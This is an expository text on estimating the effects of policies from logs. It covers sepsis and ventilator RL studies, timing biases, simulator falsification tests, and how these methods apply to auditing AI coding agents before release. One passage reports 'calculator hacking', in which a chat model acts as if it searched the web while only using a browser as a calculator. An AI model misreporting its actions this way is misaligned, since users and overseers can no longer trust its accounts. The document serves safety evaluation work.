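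Suppose a request to a server times out in 2% of runs, whether the agent copies a file or moves it. The software's messages name the command, so a failure reads "copy timed out" or "move timed out". The log shows that a copy timed out, and the auditor wants to know whether a move would have timed out too. If the auditor treats the two timeout messages as one outcome and the two success messages as another, stability implies that the move would certainly have timed out. If the auditor treats every message as a separate outcome, the probability that the move would have timed out could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and Gumbel-max gives 2%.

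Either answer could be right. If the server was down at the time, the move would have failed too. If the timeout came from a momentary conflict with another program, a move would probably have avoided it. The auditor should decide how to group the messages by finding out what caused the timeout, for example from the server's status records, rather than by comparing the messages' wording. The auditor should also settle the grouping before anyone sees the results, because here it changes the answer from 2% to 100%.

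Stability can also allow changes that an expert would rule out. Haugh and Singal describe a treatment that leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%, lowers the chance of a middling one from 30% to 20%, and raises the chance of the best one from 50% to 60%. Suppose an untreated patient had the middling outcome. Stability allows the treatment to have made this patient worse off, because it lowers the chance of the middling outcome but not of the bad one. Doctors may know that the treatment never makes a patient worse off, just as an engineer may know that an extra backup never makes a data loss worse. The auditor should then add this knowledge to the calculation directly. In the breast cancer case, a similar assumption narrowed the range much more than stability did.

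Counterfactual monotonicity can also hide near misses, which is a more serious weakness. Suppose an agent's disk is nearly full in 10% of episodes. In those episodes, copying one folder succeeds slowly, and copying the whole project would fail. In another 1%, the network is down and both commands fail. In all other episodes, both succeed quickly. The log shows a slow copy of one folder, so the disk must have been nearly full, and copying the whole project would certainly have failed.

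An auditor who knows only the probabilities would get a different answer. Copying the whole project fails in 11% of episodes, and copying one folder could also have failed. Counterfactual monotonicity therefore limits the chance of failure in this episode to 11%. The formulas give exactly 11% instead of a range, so the auditor gets no sign that something might be wrong. Without the two assumptions, the range is 0 to 100%, which includes the truth. If the log had recorded the free disk space, the nearly full disk would be part of the known state instead of the noise, and every noise model would correctly predict the failure.

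## How such estimates have fared in healthcare

All of these methods rest on assumptions that a log can't confirm, so it matters how well they have worked in medicine, where researchers have used them most. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from the past decade that learned treatment policies from patient records. Three of them tested the policy on people in a prospective trial, and two used a simulator. The other 45 relied entirely on historical records, so most of the evidence consists of forecasts that nobody has compared with what happens to patients under the new policies.

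### The AI Clinician

The best-known estimate comes from Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018). In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, they sorted the recorded conditions of intensive-care patients into 750 states. From these records, their program learned which doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to choose every four hours to maximize expected 90-day survival. Using weighted importance sampling, the researchers estimated that this policy would do reliably better than the doctors had. In a second set of records, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses that matched the program's.

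Low mortality among patients whose doses matched the program's doesn't show that matching helped them. Suppose that 5% of 500 stable patients and 40% of 500 unstable patients die, whatever dose they get. Stable patients need little treatment, so doctors and the program agree on the dose for 80% of them, but for only 20% of the unstable patients. The death rate is then 12% among patients whose doses matched and 33% among the rest, although the doses made no difference. Statistical adjustment can remove this gap only if the records show who was unstable.

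Importance sampling estimates have a similar problem. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) tested a policy of never giving either drug, and it scored better than the doctors in most repetitions. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the method discards every patient who received a drug, so it scores the no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients.

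A made-up case shows how this happens. Doctors give no drugs to 600 mildly ill patients, of whom 30 die, and give drugs to 400 severely ill patients, of whom 160 die. The overall death rate is 19%. Only the 600 untreated patients match a policy of giving no drugs, so weighted importance sampling estimates that policy's death rate as 30/600, or 5%. But the records contain no evidence of what would happen to severely ill patients without drugs. If the records include severity, ordinary importance sampling would at least have shown a warning sign, because the 600 each get a weight of 1 and the others 0, which makes the average weight 0.6 instead of 1. Weighted importance sampling hides this by dividing by the total weight.

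Komorowski and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit from this bias because, on average, it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. That rules out a simple preference for leaving patients untreated. But a patient's treatment can match a policy at every step for other reasons related to their health, and the stricter the match required, the less the matching patients may resemble the rest.

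The group of patients whose treatment matched the program's throughout also gets very small. The reply points out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the program's preferred treatment more than 5% of the time. That is fair evidence of coverage at a single step in those states. But the average patient had about 14 steps. Even if doctors had agreed with the program half the time at every step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have matched it throughout. *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), in its section "How big was that big data, really?", discusses this loss of data.

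The people who built the AI Clinician already knew about these problems. Six months before it appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) warned in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that confounding, high variance and poor summaries of a patient's history can all make such estimates misleading. Three of the AI Clinician's five authors also co-wrote that paper.

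#### One strange patient

Jeter and colleagues also plotted the treatment of a single patient whose blood pressure stayed around 50 for more than ten hours, well below the usual target of 65, while the doctors hardly raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues object that one patient proves nothing, and that Jeter's group had trained its own model on just 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs. Both objections are reasonable. But Komorowski's group also says that "external factors" probably explain the doctors' behavior, and such a factor is a hidden confounder if it affects treatment and is missing from the data. For example, the doctors may have agreed with the family to stop active treatment. A program that learned from such patients would associate low doses with death for reasons unrelated to the dose. How much this distorts the results depends on the number of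 such patients, which nobody can determine from records that omit the reason for the low dose.

Jeter and colleagues asked for evidence that the underlying model fitted the data. In response, Komorowski's group used the model to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. It predicted a death rate of 22.47%, and the actual rate was 22.5%. This comparison is useful for catching programming errors, but a badly confounded model would also match the actual rate, because the researchers fitted the model to records of that same policy. The match is therefore weak evidence that the model can predict how patients would fare under a different policy.

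The two groups also disagreed about what to measure. Jeter's group focused on low blood pressure, which shows within minutes whether a treatment is working. Komorowski's group preferred to measure survival, and cited trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. An auditor of a coding agent has a similar choice between counting blocked commands, which is quick, and measuring actual damage.

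In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues describe the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. The critics showed that the published estimate could have come out favorable even if the system would do worse than doctors, though they did not show that it would.

### When the log has the wrong timing

The AI Clinician's four-hour steps created a separate problem. Hospital staff measure and treat patients at irregular times, but most learning programs take one observation and one action per step. Researchers therefore divide time into equal windows and combine everything that happened within each. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, 43 of which used data processed into regular intervals.

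Here is a short stretch of a hypothetical patient's record, with blood glucose in millimoles per liter, where anything above 10 is high:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Glucose is 8 |
| 13:00 | Glucose is 15 |
| 13:14 | A nurse increases the insulin |
| 15:00 | Glucose is 9 |

The nurse saw a high reading and gave more insulin, and the glucose fell. If we divide the day into four-hour windows starting at 08:00, the first has an average glucose of 8. The second has an average of 12 and contains the increase in insulin.

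Treating the 12 as what the nurse saw before acting introduces look-ahead bias, because that average includes the reading of 9, which the insulin helped to produce. *Off by a Beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines such misalignment between observations and actions in sepsis research. Frost and colleagues take from it the remedy of pairing each action with observations from the previous window. In this example, that remedy creates a different error. The nurse now appears to have increased the insulin when glucose was a normal 8, after which it rose to 12, so a model trained on this record will learn that insulin raises blood glucose.

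Frost and colleagues looked for such reversals in the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin drips. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the dose after a high reading (median delay 14 minutes) and 2,049 in which they lowered or stopped it after a low one (median delay 8 minutes). Pairing actions with the previous window reversed the order of cause and response in more than 70% of these cases, even with one-hour windows. This is roughly what one would expect from the delays, since two events 14 minutes apart fall within the same one-hour window 77% of the time and the same four-hour window 94% of the time.

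#### A forecast compared with deployment

To find out whether this affects forecasts, Frost and colleagues used virtual patients in a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They changed the simulator so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to 2 hours. A competent but imperfect program treated the virtual patients and produced the log. The researchers then trained new policies on several versions of this log, predicted each policy's results with fitted Q-evaluation, and ran the policies in the simulator to measure their actual results.

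Policies trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timings. Fitted Q-evaluation on the windowed data did not reveal this, and predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the original data.

Hidden confounding can't be the explanation, because the simulated doctor acted on observations in the log. Testing on held-out patients wouldn't have exposed the error either, since the analyst would have processed their records in the same way. The forecasts were too high partly because each policy had learned to exploit false patterns in its data, and the same patterns then appeared in the evaluation. An auditor evaluating a policy that engineers wrote by hand would avoid some of that optimism, but would still be working from a log in which insulin appears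 to raise glucose.

Frost and colleagues also tried splitting each decision in the log into repeated ten-minute steps without averaging anything. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate, although the resulting policies were mostly poor. This version of the log would have been good enough for an audit.

The size of these effects may not carry over to real hospitals, because the simulator tracks few variables and its intervals between decisions are random, whereas real staff act sooner when a patient gets worse. Still, this is a rare experiment in which researchers could compare an offline forecast with the results of deployment, and a routine step in preparing the data turned a fairly good forecast into a bad one.

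#### The cost of shorter steps

Shorter windows distort the order of events less but create more decisions, which makes importance weights more extreme. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured this on 18,377 intensive-care stays. They trained sepsis policies with steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and evaluated them on a held-out 15% of the stays (about 2,750). The table shows one set of policies, each evaluated at the step size it was trained on.

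| Step | Most decisions per patient | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 95.8% | 93.5% to 97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 95.2% | 92.6% to 97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 94.9% | 92.5% to 96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 94.1% | 92.0% to 95.7% | 306 |

Survival under the doctors was 94.1%, which lies inside all four intervals. Sun and Tang conclude from their wider set of comparisons that policies with steps of one or two hours were the most stable and performed best overall. The differences in estimated survival are too small to confirm this. The sixfold difference in effective sample size is much clearer, although it comes from the same patients and hours of care.

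In this table, the estimates rise as the effective sample size falls. Sun and Tang saw the same pattern when choosing among candidate policies: estimated survival was close to 100% for policies that few patients matched, and fell as more patients matched. Luck is probably a large part of this. When about 6% of patients die, a group of ten has a 54% chance of having no deaths. A researcher who tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimate will tend to pick one that happened to match a few survivors. To avoid this, Sun and Tang set a minimum effective sample size before choosing, though they had to pick the minimum by hand.

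The intervals are less reliable than they look. For one of the other policies in the study, estimated survival was 96.9%, with an interval from 91.6% to 99.9% and an effective sample size of 2.2. Two survivors out of two patients would be compatible with a death rate as high as 78%. Sun and Tang calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on random resamples of the same patients. If the few patients with large weights all survived, nearly every resample will also show high survival. Several of the study's fitted Q-evaluation estimates lie outside the 95% intervals reported for them.

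### Recent claims of benefit

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues studied when doctors should add vasopressin for patients with septic shock who are already on norepinephrine (*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, JAMA, 2025). They learned a rule from hourly records that would start vasopressin earlier and in more patients than doctors did. Patients whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die in the hospital. The data came from four collections of American hospital records, and the evaluation was entirely retrospective.

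*ABC'S of AI* (2026), a guide to help clinicians read such studies, approves of the focus on mortality but questions the score that the program maximized. The score subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point each time the norepinephrine dose came down. If a policy raised the death rate by 5 percentage points, it would lose an average of 1 point per patient, which one extra dose reduction per patient would offset. A higher expected score therefore doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, and an auditor should estimate the harm itself instead of a total that includes it.

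The guide also recommends repeating the analysis while discounting later results much more heavily, by a factor of 0.5 to 0.7 per step instead of 0.9 to 0.99. This would help isolate the treatment's short-term effects, but it would be of little use for measuring effects on deaths. With hourly steps and a factor of 0.7, a death one day later would count for about 0.02% of its full weight.

The *Journal of Intensive Care* published a study of VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings, in October 2026. The system's developers, at Seoul National University Hospital, the Mayo Clinic and other centers, built it with records from 3,002 adults and tested it on records from 283 others at the Seoul hospital and 1,011 at Mayo. After the developers used weighting to make the groups comparable, patients whose care more closely resembled the recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days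 in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo.

Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) explains that those figures are associations. Nobody assigned patients to treatment that followed VentPilot's advice. Doctors may agree with VentPilot more often when a patient is easy to manage, as in the example of the stable and unstable patients. Weighting corrects only for differences that the hospitals recorded, but a doctor may have chosen a setting because of something the data captured poorly. Nonalgorithmic also notes that the larger estimated benefit comes from the smaller group.

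The developers separately used fitted Q-evaluation, which favored VentPilot over the doctors. Both results come from the same kind of historical records, so the second does not independently confirm the first, even though the calculation is different. An important cause missing from those records could make both results too favorable.

### Other hospitals and human trials

Many of these studies repeat the evaluation on records from somewhere else. Peine, Hallawa and colleagues did so for VentAI, another program that sets ventilators, in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* (2021). Its estimated score was 83.3 on the original records and 84.1 on a second database, compared with 51.1 for physicians. Roggeveen and colleagues (2021) evaluated a sepsis treatment policy on records from the United States and Amsterdam.

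A similar estimate from a second database makes it less likely that the policy depends on the quirks of one hospital. But the second evaluation makes the same assumptions as the first, so it does not check the estimate. If doctors in both places act on bedside signs that neither database contains, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The records also contain relatively little evidence about how patients would do under VentAI, because it chose low breath volumes about three times as often as physicians did and changed settings more often.

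The second database may not represent other hospitals very well, either. Komorowski and colleagues had to exclude many hospitals from the AI Clinician's second database because those hospitals didn't record drug infusion rates in real time. The database was also too large for them to match the time window to the onset of each patient's sepsis, as they had with the first. They used the first 72 hours of intensive care instead, so the two sets of records can cover different stages of the illness. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) warns more generally that these estimates may not hold in other settings or as medical practice changes, and advises treating most such results as hypotheses.

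A human trial can check such an estimate. The three studies with human trials in the review by Frost and colleagues are Gao, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) on brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) on blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, and Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) on a digital therapy for incontinence after prostate surgery. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe their study as a proof of concept, and Fan, Huang and colleagues describe theirs as a pilot. All three policies were also evaluated retrospectively, so the estimates could be compared with the trial results, but Frost and colleagues don't report how close any of them came.

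None of the sepsis policies in the review had reached a trial. Sepsis is the disease that researchers have studied most in this way, but they have compared estimates with a known truth only in simulators. In Oberst and Sontag's simulator experiment, every estimate for a harmful policy was too high.

### Hospital records and agent logs

An agent auditor has a big advantage over these researchers, because a company can log the agent's full input and the probability of each token it writes. Medical records don't contain the probability that a doctor would have chosen a different dose, so Sun and Tang had to estimate those probabilities from patients in similar states. When they used a neural network to estimate them instead, the effective sample sizes were so low that they left the results out.

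Exact probabilities also make long episodes easier to handle. If the old and new policies treat most steps identically, the ratio at those steps is exactly 1, and only the steps where they differ affect the weight. With estimated probabilities, small errors at every step multiply. Exact probabilities don't help in this way with a new model, which differs a little at almost every step. The ratios then multiply across all 80 commands in a run, as they do across a patient's 80 hourly decisions.

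Coverage can be worse for agents than for patients. Hospital records contain varied treatment decisions because doctors disagree with one another. An agent running at temperature 0 makes almost the same choice every time it faces the same situation, so a company that wants useful logs has to let the agent vary its choices where that is safe.

Timing errors should be easier to avoid with agents, because the software that runs an agent handles each input, action and result in order. But they can return when an auditor combines the agent's log with other records. Suppose a disk alarm goes off at 14:03:05 and the agent deletes some files at 14:03:20. If the auditor matches each command with the server's average readings for the previous minute, the deletion will seem unprompted and the alarm will look like its result. The auditor should instead match each command with the last information the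 agent received before issuing it. If the records come from machines whose clocks disagree by more than a few seconds, the auditor will need sequence numbers to do this. The log should also link the result of each background job to the step that started it. If a migration started at step 3 fails at step 9, for example, the failure could otherwise be wrongly attributed to the command at step 9.

Hospitals have two advantages over companies that deploy agents. They usually know whether a patient died, while a company may not notice for months that an agent corrupted a file or leaked a password. Episodes with undetected harm go into the estimate as safe. Human bodies also change slowly, so ten-year-old records can still help predict how patients respond to a drug, whereas a coding agent's model, tools and permissions may all change within a few weeks.

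The remaining difference is that forecasts about AI agents are easier to check than forecasts about sepsis treatments. An auditor with a sandbox can run the agent again, as Zhao and colleagues did, but a sepsis researcher needs a clinical trial.

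## Tests that can refute an estimate

When an agent acts on real users or other companies' servers, an auditor often can't rerun it to check a forecast and has to compare the forecast with existing records instead. This comparison can refute a forecast but can't prove that it is correct.

Suppose a simulator predicts how often an agent causes harm if it migrates a database and then restarts the service. In the log, the agent did this in 40% of episodes, and 10% of those ended in harm. The log doesn't record what the same two actions would have done in the other 60%, so the Manski bound described earlier puts the harm rate over all episodes between 4% and 64%. A simulator that predicts 2% must therefore be wrong. One that predicts 4% could be perfect or badly wrong, and more data of the same kind wouldn't determine which, because any rate in the range fits the log.

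Cornish and colleagues use this asymmetry to build a general test for digital twins, which are simulators meant to predict how a real process will respond to different actions. They prove that if any episodes in a log used actions other than the ones being evaluated, the log can't determine what the evaluated actions would do across all episodes. Showing that a simulator is right therefore requires a further assumption, usually that there is no hidden confounder.

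### What a correct simulator has to predict

Here, a simulator counts as correct if, for every starting situation and every sequence of actions, its episodes have the same distribution as the real episodes that would follow. Such a simulator also gives the right averages for any policy that chooses actions based on its observations.

A hidden confounder can make it misleading to test the simulator against logged episodes that contain the same actions. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a car simulator. Hard braking makes a car with old brake pads skid, so drivers who know their pads are old avoid it. The records then show hard braking mostly in cars with new pads, where it works. They would therefore match a simulator that ignored the effect of old pads, but not an accurate one.

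The worst-case range of 4% to 64% avoids this problem because it holds for any hidden confounder. Cornish and colleagues extend it to subgroups that depend on what happens during an episode, which narrows the range and shows where a simulator fails.

Suppose an auditor wants the harm rate of "migrate, then roll back" in cases where the migration gives a warning. The agent migrated in 900 of 1,000 logged episodes, and 300 of those migrations gave a warning. It rolled back 270 of the 300, and 27 of the 270 ended in harm. Nobody knows which of the 100 episodes without a migration would have given a warning, so the auditor should keep every episode that fits the subgroup up to the point where its actions depart from the sequence. These are the 300 with a warning and all 100 without a migration.

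Let $K$ mean that the auditor keeps the episode, $M$ that its actions match the whole sequence, and $Y=1$ that it ends in harm. The harm rate $Q$ in the subgroup then satisfies

$$P(M,\,Y=1\mid K)\;\le\;Q\;\le\;P(M,\,Y=1\mid K)+P(\text{not }M\mid K).$$

The lower end is 27/400, or 6.8%. The upper end adds the 130 kept episodes that don't match, for 157/400, or 39.3%. Some of the 100 episodes may not belong in the subgroup, but including them can only widen the range. Suppose the agent also rolled back six of the 600 migrations that gave no warning. The sequence then occurs in 27.6% of all episodes, so a range for all episodes would be 72 points wide instead of 33.

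Cornish and colleagues prove that no method can narrow these ranges without further assumptions. They also show that the subgroup generally can't be defined by an exact value of a continuous measurement, so an auditor can ask about disks more than 90% full but not those exactly 93.72% full.

### From a range to a test

A correct simulator's harm rate can't lie below the lower end of the range or above the upper end. These are two hypotheses that the auditor can try to reject. Both ends come from a limited number of episodes, so the test needs a margin for chance. For an outcome that lies between $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ in $n$ independent episodes, Hoeffding's inequality gives the margin

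$$\Delta=(y_{\text{up}}-y_{\text{lo}})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of rejecting a correct simulator. The simulator's own rate gets a margin of the same form, based on the number of simulated runs. The auditor rejects the simulator for predicting too little harm if its rate plus its margin is still below the lower end minus the log's margin.

In the example where the simulator predicts 2% and the range starts at 4%, the gap is 2 points. If the auditor has run the simulator so often that the 2% is practically exact, they can assign the whole 5% risk of error to the log, which changes $\ln(2/\alpha)$ to $\ln(1/\alpha)$. The margin is then 2.7 points with 2,000 logged episodes, which is too wide to reject the simulator, and 1.2 points with 10,000, which is narrow enough. If the simulator's rate also comes from a sample, the test needs about 18,500 logged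 episodes and as many simulated ones.

Hoeffding's margin must hold for any outcome between the two limits, so it is wider than necessary for rare yes-or-no harms. An exact binomial test needs far less data. In a log of 300 episodes, 4% is 12 episodes that contain the sequence and end in harm. If the simulator's estimate of 2% were right, a log of that size would have 12 or more such episodes only about 2% of the time. An auditor with 2,000 episodes should therefore try the binomial test before deciding that the log is too small.

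A simulator's prediction of 30% falls inside the range, so neither test gives a reason to reject the simulator, however large the log. An auditor who could rule out hidden confounding would compare the 30% with a weighted estimate from the log and might easily reject the simulator. It is often reasonable to assume no hidden confounding when an agent acts alone on fully logged input, and relying only on the worst case would then discard evidence.

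Testing a simulator in many subgroups will reject some correct predictions by chance. Cornish and colleagues limit this with Holm's method, which orders the tests by p-value (the smallest $\alpha$ at which a test would reject). The smallest p-value has to be below 5% divided by the number of hypotheses, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on. Rejections stop at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold, which keeps the chance of even one false rejection to at most 5%. With 1,442 hypotheses, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0035%, which makes the Hoeffding margins about 1.7 times as wide as for a single test at 5%. An auditor should therefore test only the subgroups that matter for the decision, and choose them using episodes that the test won't use.

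### Testing a simulator of the human body

Cornish and colleagues tried the method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of human physiology. The real data came from 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They used the first four hours of each stay and sorted each hour's treatment into one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose. They chose which subgroups, treatments and measurements to test using 583 patients, and used the other 11,094 for the tests. They generated 26,115 simulated patients with Pulse.

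The tests rejected 85 of 1,442 hypotheses, two for each of 721 situations. Without subgroups, they rejected 22 of 690. The table shows some of the measurements, with margins from Hoeffding's inequality and from bootstrapping.

| Measurement | Hypotheses | Rejected, Hoeffding | Rejected, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chloride | 94 | 24 | 47 |
| Sodium | 94 | 21 | 46 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 | 43 |
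| Calcium | 88 | 5 | 44 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 | 8 |
| Mean blood pressure | 92 | 0 | 3 |
| All measurements | 1,442 | 85 | 281 |

A prediction can't be both too low and too high, so at most half of the hypotheses for any measurement can fail. With the bootstrap, Pulse failed in every situation tested for chloride, skin temperature and calcium. With Hoeffding's margins, it failed for calcium in only five of 44. A reader who saw only the Hoeffding results might think Pulse predicts calcium fairly well. The bootstrap counts are rough, though, because the researchers used 100 resamples per interval, too few to measure probabilities as small as Holm's method requires.

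Pulse made consistent errors, such as chloride levels and skin temperatures that were too low and sodium and glucose levels that were too high. Users of the version tested can set a patient's starting blood pressure, heart rate and breathing rate, but the other vital signs and the blood chemistry start at default values. All but two of the 85 rejections concern measurements with default starting values. The fault may therefore lie in how Pulse sets up a patient as much as in how it models treatment. An agent simulator that starts every episode with an empty disk could fail in the same way.

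The study also shows that a direct comparison can mislead. Plots of simulated and real glucose levels for two situations looked much like each other, but the test rejected Pulse in only one of them. The results differed because of the patients who had received other treatments, whom a direct comparison leaves out.

This test works best on simulators built without the log. It has little power to refute an estimate that comes from the log itself. In the earlier example of 1,000 database changes, where users held back many of the risky ones, the wrong estimate of 5% passes because it lies inside the worst-case range of 3.5% to 33.5%. The checks below can do better, and are listed roughly from least to most effort.

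### Reproducing what the log already shows

The simplest check is to estimate the logging policy's harm rate and compare it with the rate the auditor counts in the logs. If a simulator gets this rate wrong, it has a programming error, bad starting conditions or a poor model of the tools. The AI Clinician's model passed this test, but the test is easy to pass because engineers often fit simulators to the same episodes.

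When an estimate uses importance weights, the auditor checks the logged probabilities. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) recommends comparing how often an action appears in the log with how often it should appear given those probabilities. If the logged probability of a deletion is 2% in each of 10,000 decisions, there should be about 200 deletions, and a count of 300 would mean the probabilities are wrong. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) uses a large log of online advertisements and instead checks that the weights average about 1.

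Neither check can detect a hidden confounder if the auditor estimated the probabilities from the log, as *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows. In the database example, the weights average exactly 1, but the estimate is about half the true rate.

When the logging probabilities come from a fitted model, the auditor should also check that model separately for each kind of decision. In Ozolcer and Bae's check of their health coach, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.050 for the choice between brief and detailed answers, but 0.157 for the choice of tool. The larger gap weakens their main comparison, which was between always using a tool and never using one.

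A low effective sample size is a reason to be cautious about the log, but it isn't enough to judge a policy. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) found that effective sample size helped to identify which logs would support a good estimate. It was almost useless among candidate policies evaluated on the same log, with a median rank correlation of −0.11.

### Predicting a release that has already happened

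A company that has released several versions of an agent can test whether the log from one version would have predicted the harm rate of the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test at OpenAI, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the newer model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in these replies and, after the release, in the newer model's replies to real users.

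For misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Most of its predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method didn't beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its predictions were closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and no better on the overall score the researchers had chosen in advance. Any back-test needs this baseline, since a forecast can look accurate merely because little has changed.

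The largest error was for "calculator hacking," in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product, not from changes in what users asked.

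An auditor can make the same comparison for the old model before the new one is released. The simulation estimated GPT-5.2's rate of harassing content at 37.6 per 100,000, but the real rate was 56.0. It then predicted 36.5 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 63.4. Scaling up that forecast to correct for the error on GPT-5.2 would have given a closer estimate of 54. The same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, so it isn't reliable.

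The forecasts also need to be dated. Williams and colleagues registered theirs before the release, then improved the method and registered new ones before looking at the results. Afterward they found two errors in their baselines, and correcting these weakened their case. The paper includes all three versions, so readers can judge the effect of each change.

Each of these forecasts covers a single reply, but coding agents may make hundreds of tool calls. To simulate their runs, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, giving it the original run, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool output. A second model was then shown a real run and a simulated one and asked to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the tool simulator had none of these materials. A simulator that fails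 this test needs work, but even one that passes could give the wrong harm rate, because the judge may overlook the rare details that lead to harm.

A back-test can reveal changes in users, tools or the model that the forecast didn't allow for, but it can miss a stable confounder. If users hold back the same risky database changes after every release, a forecast of a 5% harm rate among the changes they let the agent apply will stay accurate. It will fail only when the company removes the users' review and lets the agent apply every change.

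### Outcomes that the change cannot affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the change can't influence. If the estimate shows an effect on it, something is wrong with the estimate.

In the database example, the auditor could use outages in the month before each change as the outcome. Suppose 4% of routine changes and 30% of risky ones involve a table that had such an outage. Among the agent's 700 changes, 41 do, so the estimated rate for a policy of letting the agent apply every change is 5.9%. No policy can affect earlier outages, so the estimate should match the actual rate among all 1,000 changes, which is 9.2%. The gap shows that users gave the agent the safer work, even though the log doesn't record which changes were risky. The auditor can then add recent outages to the recorded causes, but the next check will need a different outcome.

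Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, applied a related idea to the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A program had learned which drugs to give to prevent further clots. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated that it would do better than the doctors by 0.0101 on a score based mainly on disability after three months, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0002). By Rhee's approximate calculation, a hidden cause would have to multiply risks by about 18 to account for the gain.

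Rhee then trained a model to predict the outcomes from information recorded before treatment, and subtracted these predictions from the score. The estimated gain fell by three-quarters to 0.0025, which could easily be chance. Treatment can't change anything that happened before it, so a gain that disappears after this subtraction probably reflects how ill the patients already were. The subtraction may also remove some real benefit, but Rhee estimates this at no more than about 27%, which is too little to explain the fall.

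The calculation about hidden causes did not detect the error because it came from how the evaluation handled severity, which was in the records. An agent auditor can run the same test by predicting harm from the task description and the state of the system before the agent's first action. If the new policy seems to reduce this predicted harm, some of the estimated improvement comes from easier jobs rather than better decisions.

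A negative control can detect only hidden confounders that also affect the control outcome. If the control outcome is last month's outages, for example, the test would not detect confounding by the time of day when users work.

### Agreement with a small randomized trial

The strongest of these checks is a randomized trial on whatever part of the agent's work the company is willing to include in one. In *Falsification before Extrapolation in Causal Effect Estimation*, Hussain, Oberst, Shih and Sontag (2022) show how to use the trial's results to judge estimates for the rest of the work.

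Suppose a company can randomize a gate on test systems but not on production systems. It has three estimates from its logs, each adjusting for different recorded causes. The table shows the change in the harm rate in percentage points. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 1 point for the trial and 0.5 points for each estimate.

| | Test systems | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
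| Randomized trial | −4.0 | no trial |
| Estimate A | −3.5 | −2.0 |
| Estimate B | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Estimate C | −5.0 | −6.0 |

The auditor divides each estimate's distance from the trial by the standard error of the difference, $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}=1.12$. For B, this gives 3.1, above the method's cutoff of 2.24 for this case, so the auditor drops B and keeps A and C. Either could still be wrong on production systems, so the auditor reports a range that covers both confidence intervals rather than averaging the two estimates. The range for the gate's reduction in harm on production systems is 0.9 to 7.1 points.

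With a large enough sample, this range contains the true effect at least 95% of the time, provided at least one of the estimates is right for both kinds of system. That assumption is the weak point, because an estimate can be accurate on test systems, where little is at stake, but confounded on production systems, where users step in. The method can also reject a good estimate if the systems in the trial differ from those in the log.

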